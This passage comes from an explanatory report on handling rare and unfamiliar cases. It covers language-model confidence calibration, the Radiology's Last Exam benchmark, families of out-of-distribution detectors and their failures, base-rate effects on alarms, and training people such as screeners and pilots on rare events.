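| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only one point above its accuracy, but it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence was 27 points below its accuracy, yet it was the only model that tended to be more confident when it was right, and only weakly. For the other five, confidence either had no detectable relation to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Someone who checked only the least confident answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 or GPT-4o would have tended to check answers that were already correct.

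DeepSeek V4's result is partly due to its confidence ratings staying so close to 88% that they were unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

Asking for confidence in a different way did not help the weaker models. When Lee asked for a probability for each of the three possible writers, DeepSeek gave the true writer 25% on average, less than the 33% it would have given by treating all three as equally likely.

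This test is very narrow because all 1,081 of Lee's sessions used the same three short texts. A negative correlation may therefore mainly mean that a model was especially confident about one text it kept misreading. Errors also come in groups, because a model that assigns one text to the wrong writer must get at least one other wrong. The correlations are therefore less certain than they would be with the same number of independent answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Lee included it only to compare it with a newer OpenAI model.

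Lee chose texts that would mislead anyone who judged age by writing style, so Gigerenzer's objection about unrepresentative test questions applies here too. People might have made the same mistakes, but none took the test. The results don't show that these models' confidence is uninformative on other tasks. Fable 5.2, a later version of the model that did best here, gave much more informative confidence when asked to identify authors. Resolution therefore has to be measured on the task where someone plans to rely on the model's confidence.

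### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* compares doctors and AI models on the same difficult images. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India published the first version in September 2025. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025). Each case was a single X-ray, CT or MRI image that pointed to one clear diagnosis. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

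| Reader | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Four radiology trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The instructions required the models to give only a diagnosis, without any statement of uncertainty, so the first version measured accuracy but not whether the models could identify when they were likely to be wrong.

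Models soon improved. In November 2025, the same team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% in a single run on a website and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface.

It is less clear whether Gemini surpassed the trainees, because the original paper's numbers for them are inconsistent. The paper gives them 45% overall, but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those three scores average about 56%, which is higher than Gemini's first result and almost the same as its second. This discrepancy doesn't affect the gap between the models and the qualified radiologists.

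RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and scores both accuracy and confidence, which is rated from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000, or 10 points per case if all cases count equally.

Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 of the 200 cases correctly and always claim full confidence when they answer. The first answers every case, gets 80 wrong and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second says "I don't know" on 50 of those 80 and scores 1,200 − 300 = 900. The second reader scores higher only because they are better at recognising when not to answer.

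On the confidence-weighted measure, the panel of radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, nearly level with the radiologists, but it can't have scored more than 758. Most of the gap between Gemini and the radiologists must therefore come from how it rated its confidence in its answers or from how rarely it declined to answer.

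A model could gain 230 points, almost closing the gap between 758 and 988.7, by changing just 23 wrong answers from full confidence to "I don't know". According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight and specialist medical models were especially likely to answer nearly everything.

The scoring rule may also encourage readers to exaggerate. If the points won and lost rise in proportion to the confidence rating k, a reader with a probability p of being right can expect a score proportional to

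k × p − k × (1 − p) = k(2p − 1)

Whenever p is above 50%, a higher rating gives a higher expected score. A reader who is 60% sure therefore does best to claim full confidence, the same as one who is 99% sure. If the rule instead penalised the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the first reader would do best to say 60%.

The published results cover Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro, not the newer Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon. The best score on the first version nearly doubled in about three months, so the 2026 results may understate what current models can do. The CRASH Lab plans to keep adding new models.

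### How fair the comparison is

The radiologists who built the first version chose difficult cases, so its scores don't measure how often doctors or models go wrong in ordinary practice. Difficult cases also aren't always rare. One of the 50 was acute appendicitis, a common condition, and GPT-5 got it wrong.

The selection may have favoured people. Both radiologists had to have encountered each kind of case within the previous five years, which excluded diseases too rare for both to have seen recently. They also judged difficulty from a human point of view. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared people's and models' results on 828 questions from Spain's specialist entrance exams for health professionals. How easy the questions were for people correlated at only 0.40 with how easy they were for models, compared with about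 0.63 in a simulation where the models were uniformly better. Choosing cases that challenge radiologists therefore won't reliably find the cases that models handle worst.

A test made up only of diseased patients also can't measure false alarms. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) points out that when every image contains the finding, a system that always answers "yes" can beat a radiologist. On a balanced set of chest X-rays, the models that used the image answered "yes" on 40% to 49% of the cases without the finding, and both radiologists were more accurate than every system. Radiology's Last Exam is less vulnerable to this because it asks for a specific diagnosis. But every case in its first version had a disease, so it could not measure how often a reader would diagnose one in a healthy patient.

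The first version of the test gave readers one image and no patient history. Radiologists normally also have the reason for the scan, other views and earlier images. Withholding this information probably hurts them, but it may hurt models too, and the test can't show which would gain more from having it. A patient history doesn't always help, either. Fawver's team found that misleading histories biased radiologists.

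Ratings on version 2.0's confidence scale are also hard to compare across readers, since a 3 could mean 70% sure for a radiologist and 95% sure for a model. Radiologists' ordinary words need checking too. MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes a way to measure how well phrases such as "possibly" match how often the finding is present, and the team used the same method on language models. If a model's ratings are too high overall but still lower for its doubtful answers, adjusting them could fix much of the problem. No such adjustment will help if the ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The CRASH Lab could distinguish these cases by publishing how often each reader was right at each rating, along with each reader's AUROC.

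## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer who can't rely on a model's confidence can add a detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Each of the five main families of detector relies on a different assumption about how unfamiliar inputs behave, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. They also report AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one.

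### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax probability:

score = max_k p_k

It assumes that a network spreads its probability over several classes when it meets something new. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it can't show whether all of them are low. Two other scores keep that information:

largest logit = max_k ℓ_k

energy = −ln Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

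Both assume that familiar inputs produce large logits, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. A familiar input should therefore have low energy.

Suppose one image produces logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another produces 3, −5 and −6. In both cases the first class leads the others by 8 and 9, so softmax gives it the same confidence, 99.95%. But the energies are about −10 and −3, so a detector with a threshold of −6 would accept the first image and flag the second.

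When one class has a much higher logit than the rest, energy is almost exactly the largest logit with its sign reversed. The two scores differ more when many classes have similar logits. If a thousand classes all had a logit of 3, the energy would be −9.9, almost as low as for the first image, even though the logits would not favor any class.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain what softmax loses with a short identity:

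ln(highest softmax probability) = largest logit + energy

Familiar inputs tend to raise the first term and lower the second, so the two partly cancel out. The researchers give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network gave a confidence of 1.0 to one of those photographs and 0.99 to an image of a house number, but their energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11 respectively.

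Across six sets of unfamiliar images, switching from softmax scores to energy scores cut the average share of images the detector accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%. AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. The benefit of energy scores therefore depends partly on where the developer sets the threshold.

### Distance from the training examples

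Other detectors look at the features in the network's last hidden layer, z, and measure how far they are from the features of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features of each class, μ_c:

distance = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a class, so a departure from the average counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Being 5 units from the average adds 0.25 to the distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

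This formula treats each class as a single cloud of points, all with the same shape. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to individual training examples:

distance = |z − z_(k)|

where z_(k) is the k-th closest training example. Both detectors assume that new things have unusual features. They can't detect the white house from earlier if the network represents it in the same way as a snowfield.

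### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns what its training data look like, without needing class labels. Many such models can estimate a probability density p(x) for any input, and the detector's score is

score = −ln p(x)

In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported an exception to the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have a low density. Models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to their training photographs.

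A model can assign a high density to an unfamiliar image because the densest point in a distribution need not resemble a typical sample. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model draws each number independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where every number is 0, which might be a plain grey picture. This point has about e^1536 times the density of a typical draw, but the model will practically never produce it, because there are so many more ways for the numbers to vary than for all of them to be close to 0. An unfamiliar image that is smoother than the training images can get a high density for the same reason.

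What the model learns can add to the problem. A common type of generative model tends to learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what the picture shows, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Images of house numbers may fit those pixel patterns very well.

In 2019, Nalisnick's team proposed measuring typicality instead of density. A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. In the example above, nearly every draw lies about √3072, or 55, from the all-zero point. The grey picture lies at a distance of 0, so the test would flag it.

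Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the test checks. If the test used the average of the 3,072 numbers instead of their distance from zero, the grey picture would look typical, because ordinary draws also average close to 0. A picture in which every number is 1 has a typical distance from zero, exactly √3072, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The training data alone don't determine which properties matter, so a developer has to decide.

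They also argue that even a perfect density estimate would answer a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the bottom half. In their simplest example, familiar measurements average 0, unfamiliar ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, would treat larger numbers as always more unfamiliar and reach 0.92, the best possible score.

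Real models can behave this way too. Li and colleagues tested models of various sizes trained on photographs of celebrities. As the models became better at describing new celebrity photographs, they first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images and then got worse. A newer image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. It could often reconstruct those textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

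### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. This separates two reasons for uncertainty:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement, where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Here p_m is the prediction of model m, p̄ is the average of all M predictions, and H measures how spread out a prediction is. If two models both give a picture a 50% chance of being a dog and a 50% chance of being a cat, H(p̄) is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one model is certain it is a dog and the other is certain it is a cat, H(p̄) is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement.

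This method assumes that training examples make the models agree on familiar inputs but let them differ on others. Li and colleagues point out that more familiar data should make the models agree more on all inputs, even though the world still contains just as many unfamiliar things. They tested this with many plausible versions of the final layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the versions became more alike and detected unfamiliar inputs less well.

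That experiment probably overstates the problem for separately trained networks, because all the versions shared the same features. When networks learn their own features, their predictions can differ in more ways. But if they all learn the same shortcut, they may still give the same wrong answer.

### Training on sample outliers

The last family gives the classifier examples of unfamiliar things during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. The most common version, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the loss:

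loss = loss on familiar examples + λ × (loss for not giving every class equal probability on the outliers)

The number λ sets how much weight the outliers get. This method assumes that the sample outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive later.

Outlier exposure works very well on small images. Liu, Owens and colleagues used a similar method, training the network to give outliers high energy, and the average share of unfamiliar images it accepted fell from 33% to 3%. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that outlier exposure raised AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on the same six kinds of test.

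The same researchers then tried it on larger images and harder tests, with two collections of outliers. The table shows some of the AUROC scores, all based on the largest logit.

| Test | Ordinary training | Outliers: pictures of places | Outliers: varied web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easier set | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| New ImageNet classes, harder set | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
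| New bird species, easier set | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| New car models, easier set | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| New aircraft models, easier set | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 82.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% |

(These averages come from the ten individual scores. The paper's own averages for the two outlier columns are lower, at 78.9% and 71.5%.)

The researchers attribute the reversal to the choice of outliers. In the small tests, the outliers were 300,000 random images, and the unfamiliar test images closely resembled some of them. In the large tests, the outliers and the unfamiliar test images were much less alike. Across their experiments, detection was worse when the outliers were further from the test images.

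Li and colleagues found the same limitation when they gave a classifier an extra output for unfamiliar things. The classifier had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of unfamiliar things were cups and skyscrapers. It learned to reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its main task. In another of their experiments, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes with a changed appearance. Teaching the network to be unsure about a wide range of images evidently made it worse at recognising familiar animals in unusual images.

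### Faulty test sets

Training with pictures of places beat ordinary training on both sets of new ImageNet classes, but on none of the other eight tests. Those two sets are also the least trustworthy. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found that many of the images contained objects from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes.

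| Test set of supposedly unfamiliar images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| New ImageNet classes, easier set | 53.4% |
| New ImageNet classes, harder set | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some labels overlapped. For example, Places included hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other pictures had a known object in the background. The tests counted it as a mistake when a detector accepted such a picture as familiar, so a better classifier could score worse by recognising an object that a weaker one missed. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes were pictures that did contain a known object.

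Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves. Another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Detectors did better on cleaned test sets, but they still failed badly on some classes in NINCO. The best combination of network and detector, which used the Mahalanobis distance, accepted as familiar 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confused with bagels. A similar network that had "fur seal" among its classes labelled 92% of the seals correctly, so they can usually be recognised in these photographs.

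The researchers also tried very simple artificial images, such as the black picture a broken camera might produce. With one modern network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, while a detector using the highest softmax probability rejected them all. Across many networks, detectors that used features gave the best results on NINCO but often failed these simple tests. A developer therefore can't choose a detector by its average score alone, or assume that a detector that works with one network will work with another.

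### Whether classifiers can detect novelty at all

Li and colleagues think these detectors have a more basic problem than poor scores or faulty tests. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs might learn to rely on pointed ears. An airplane's pointed wings might then activate the same features, and the classifier would confidently label it a cat. A detector based on logits measures how unsure the classifier is between the known classes, and one based on features measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the picture comes from a different distribution than the training data, so both could miss the airplane.

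The airplane is a thought experiment, but the researchers ran similar tests with dogs. A network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Another network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Networks with only two or three classes have little reason to learn varied features, so these tests show that the failure can happen but don't measure how common it is. Tests of larger networks are more useful. Li and colleagues tested 14 of these, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data and three other sets of images as the unfamiliar data. A threshold on the highest softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

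Familiar images can cause errors as well. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is justified. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in the Textures set, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence about unfamiliar things. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that these pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a classifier that confidently recognised a zebra would have been right.

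Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns from both familiar and unfamiliar examples, to find out how much useful information the features contain. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The researchers also tried the Mahalanobis distance using only the feature combinations that worked best for a particular test. This improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

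Larger networks with broader training do help, presumably because they learn more varied features. The table shows the share of images from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set, that an ordinary network and a very large one, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, each accepted. The larger network first learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images.

| Network | Highest softmax probability | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
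| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 45% |

Even with the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was just under 95%. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall as error that no detector using those features could remove. A more hopeful reading is that the features contained most of the information needed, and that the larger problem was knowing which of them to use.

Some kinds of broad training help more than others. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a network first trained on about 21,000 classes detected new objects very well. Several others trained on captioned images were more accurate on the known classes but surprisingly poor at detecting new ones. Broad training may also help partly because the networks have already seen the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues saw a sudden improvement in networks whose earlier training included the source of ImageNet-OOD, although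 Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect on NINCO.

Li and colleagues are right that ordinary training doesn't ensure that a classifier keeps the information a detector needs. Their results show that a detector's good score on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how well it will detect another. They don't show that detectors based on classifiers are useless, since even a poor one catches some unfamiliar inputs.

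### Catching wrong answers instead

The researchers also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Detectors based on its logits accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs from a new source, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But those pairs had the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model may have judged many of them correctly, and rejecting them all could have done more harm than good.

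In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, a definition that doesn't require deciding where the training distribution ends. When they brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't obvious which step makes a picture out-of-distribution, but it is easy to check whether the network labelled it correctly.

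They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which images were unfamiliar. In most of their tests with new classes, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images instead showed familiar classes with a changed appearance, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

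The 7% would be far higher where new classes are rare. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 belong to a new class, and the network is 93.7% accurate on the rest. It makes about 629 mistakes on familiar inputs and 10 on new ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only those 10, or 1.6% of the mistakes.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the detectors best at recognising unfamiliar images were not always best at catching errors. They improved one detector by setting it up without the training images that the network had misclassified, so that it no longer treated those images as examples of safe inputs. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

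Engineers working on camera-based landing systems for aircraft have taken up this argument. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls out-of-distribution detection "at best, a rough proxy" for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features it normally depends on are missing. This check should catch a confident prediction made without runway features, but it would probably miss a misleading scene that activated them.

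Novelty detection remains useful when the novelty itself matters, for example to a biologist looking for species new to a river. It can also be the only option when nobody has labelled examples of the errors a model will make.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar inputs. Of its 5,090 alarms, only 1.9% are real. In general,

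share of alarms that are real = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F]

where π is the share of inputs that are novel, D is the share of novel inputs that the detector catches, and F is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. To make half the alarms real without catching fewer novel inputs, the developer would have to cut F from 5% to about 0.1%.

Catching 95% is also optimistic. Using softmax with the same threshold, the average ImageNet network that Li and colleagues tested caught only 33.5% of unfamiliar images. At that rate, 0.7% of the alarms would be real.

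In the first example, an input that triggers an alarm is still 19 times as likely to be novel as a random input, and only about 1 in 19,000 of the inputs that don't trigger one is novel. But somebody has to check more than 5,000 alarms to find 95 novel inputs. Only about 2% of the alarms are for novel inputs, and at that prevalence Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 31% of targets.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it ignores how common novel inputs are. It also summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, while a system in use needs one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that researchers often choose a separate threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, which a developer can't do without knowing what will turn up. The paper recommends fixing one threshold in advance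 and using it for every test.

### When a guarantee is possible

If familiar and novel inputs overlap, so that the same image could come from either source, any detector will sometimes be wrong. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives conditions that must hold for a detector to be learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can be impossible even when the two sources don't overlap, but that a weaker guarantee is available in some cases.

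*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) identifies a practical case in which a developer can guarantee how many novel inputs a detector will catch. The developer needs a sample with only known classes, an unlabelled mixed sample that also contains some novel inputs, and an upper limit on the share of novel inputs in the mixed sample. For an insect classifier, the mixed sample could be an unsorted catch from the rivers where people will use the classifier.

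The method works by subtraction. Let F_clean(t) and F_mixed(t) be the shares of each sample with an unfamiliarity score no higher than t. If α is known exactly, the share of novel inputs with a score no higher than t is

F_novel(t) = [F_mixed(t) − (1 − α) F_clean(t)] / α

Suppose α is 10%, and at some threshold the detector accepts 95% of the clean sample and 86% of the mixed one. Then F_novel is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1, or 5%. So we can calculate that the detector catches 95% of the novel inputs without having to identify any of them.

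The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, so a detector with useless scores could meet it, but only by flagging nearly everything. It also assumes that future novel inputs will come from the same source as those in the mixed sample, so it wouldn't apply to a species that arrives from another continent next year.

Rarity makes the method very expensive. Both samples must contain more than

n = ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

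inputs, where ε is the allowed shortfall in the share of novel inputs caught and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With both set to 5%, each sample needs about 315,000 inputs if α is 10%, and about 3.5 billion if α is 0.1%. This formula covers the worst case, so smaller samples may work in practice, but the researchers' own experiments also showed that detection is hard when the samples are small or novel inputs are rare.

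### Detectors for language models

Language models write text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, so many of these detectors need changes to work on them. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained to summarise news articles but receives a cooking recipe. Its detector uses information from a text's individual tokens to judge whether the text is unfamiliar, and it improved detection for models that summarise or translate.

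Another approach treats the choice of each token as a classification. A language model gives a logit to every token it could write next, much as an image classifier gives one to every class. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use this similarity to adapt existing detectors to language models. The adapted detectors need no extra training and only one answer from the model, and they detected false statements in reasoning tasks with strong accuracy. This work aims to find false statements rather than unusual questions, which is closer to what Guérin and colleagues recommend.

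Further training on familiar text can also improve the detection of unfamiliar text, as it did in experiments with Meta's LLaMA models described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

Language models can supply outliers for other detectors too. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a model that handles both pictures and text to suggest things an image classifier might wrongly accept. This gives a developer more varied outliers with little effort, but the detector may still miss whatever the model doesn't suggest.

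It is harder to define an unfamiliar input for a general chatbot. A recipe is clearly outside a news summariser's purpose, but a chatbot has learned from much of the internet and users may ask it about almost anything. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named a paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write, the question was ordinary and the name was well known. A detector that looked only for unfamiliar text would probably not have flagged the question, and the model's internal recognition features didn't flag it either.

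## Giving people and models more experience of rare cases

Training can give people or models more rare cases in advance than their ordinary work or data would, whereas a detector can only flag a case as unfamiliar when it arises. There is good evidence that this training helps with the rare cases it includes, but much less evidence that it helps with others.

### Artificial threats in real bags

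Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was artificial. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the added images make threats more common and give screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

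Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check.

In their 2026 experiments, Becker and colleagues had students search 250 displays for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers inserted 50 extra displays at various points among the original 250, each containing a T and followed by feedback. False alarms stayed at around 1% or 2%.

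A later experiment used two targets, T and O, and tracked the students' eyes. Inserted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. The gain came from students looking at the target more often, as the share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They didn't look at more items before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

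Becker and colleagues think this is a gain in sensitivity because false alarms didn't rise, but there were too few false alarms to calculate d′. Suppose a student with a 1% false alarm rate became more willing to report a target, and so found 75.6% of targets instead of 68.0%, with no change in d′. Her false alarm rate would rise only to 1.8%, or about one extra false alarm in 120 displays without a target. That would be hard to detect, so the eye movements are better evidence that the students were searching more effectively.

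Inserted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them, so making targets seem more common was apparently enough. Students who got feedback found more targets overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), and Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback. But those averages include a separate block of displays without inserted targets or feedback, so the two groups may have differed in ability.

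### Bursts of practice

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got feedback.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers completed 300 training trials, then searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Targets appeared in 2% of these images. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and the volunteers were told whether they were right. They did as well on the 1,000 images as in the bursts, so they did not show the usual rise in misses when targets are rare.

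The volunteers also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had changed their criterion. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2 checks 10,000 bags, 200 of which contain a weapon. If her criterion moves from 1 to 0, she finds 168 weapons instead of 100, but her false alarms rise from 223 to 1,555. That is about 20 extra bag searches for each extra weapon found, and she also has to search the practice bags.

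Later studies found that practice sometimes improves sensitivity as well. The table includes the 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners and a study of cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope.

| Study | Added practice | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers searching luggage, 2007 | Bursts | About the same | More lenient |
| Cytologists checking for cervical cancer | Bursts | Higher | More lenient |
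| Airport screeners, 2013 | Bursts | Higher | More lenient |
| Chen and Howe | Targets inserted throughout | No clear change | More lenient |

Chen and Howe inserted targets throughout because the effect of a burst of targets wears off within a few dozen trials. They hoped to improve on double reading, in which two radiologists view every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person viewed each test image at first, and participants used the time saved to view extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The targets were faint letters in one experiment and fuzzy discs resembling tumours in the other.

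The extra targets tended to raise both hits and false alarms, and Chen and Howe decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial observers, so they could have missed a modest gain in d′. They also compared the method with double reading, so the results don't show that inserted targets are useless to someone working alone. But the method was slower than they had intended. In the letter experiment, people took 22.8 seconds on average to decide a target was absent, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

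The timing of feedback also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which feedback during ordinary low-prevalence work made people less willing to report a target, probably because most of it confirmed that they had been right to say "absent". Feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets makes targets seem more common, so people become more willing to report them. A hospital that told radiologists the outcome of every routine case might therefore make them miss more cancers, unless it also gave them extra scans that show cancer.

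A smaller low-prevalence effect isn't always an improvement. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) found that when people monitored moving scenes while doing a second task, the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets shrank because they missed more of the common ones.

### Emergencies that depart from the script

Airline pilots regularly practise rare emergencies in simulators. In a 2013 study, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this practice prepares airline pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) is about that study. It involved 18 experienced Boeing 747 captains and first officers, according to Aviation Week's *NASA*.

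The pilots faced three emergencies they were required to practise regularly: a stall (when the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. When these came in the usual way, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Training had taught them what to do once they knew which emergency they faced, but had given them little practice in identifying it.

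The study can't show whether training changed the pilots' sensitivity or their criterion, because it didn't count how often they reported an emergency on a normal flight. A pilot who trains only on emergencies might become too ready to see one and, for example, shut down a healthy engine.

Less predictable practice seems to help people handle new situations. In a Dutch simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar aircraft. Half knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same versions of each failure. The other ten had no such warning the first time they met each failure, and the timing, wind and side of the failure varied. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice. In a new situation that combined both failures, nine of them landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice.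 The test followed soon after the training, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

### Making rare examples count for more

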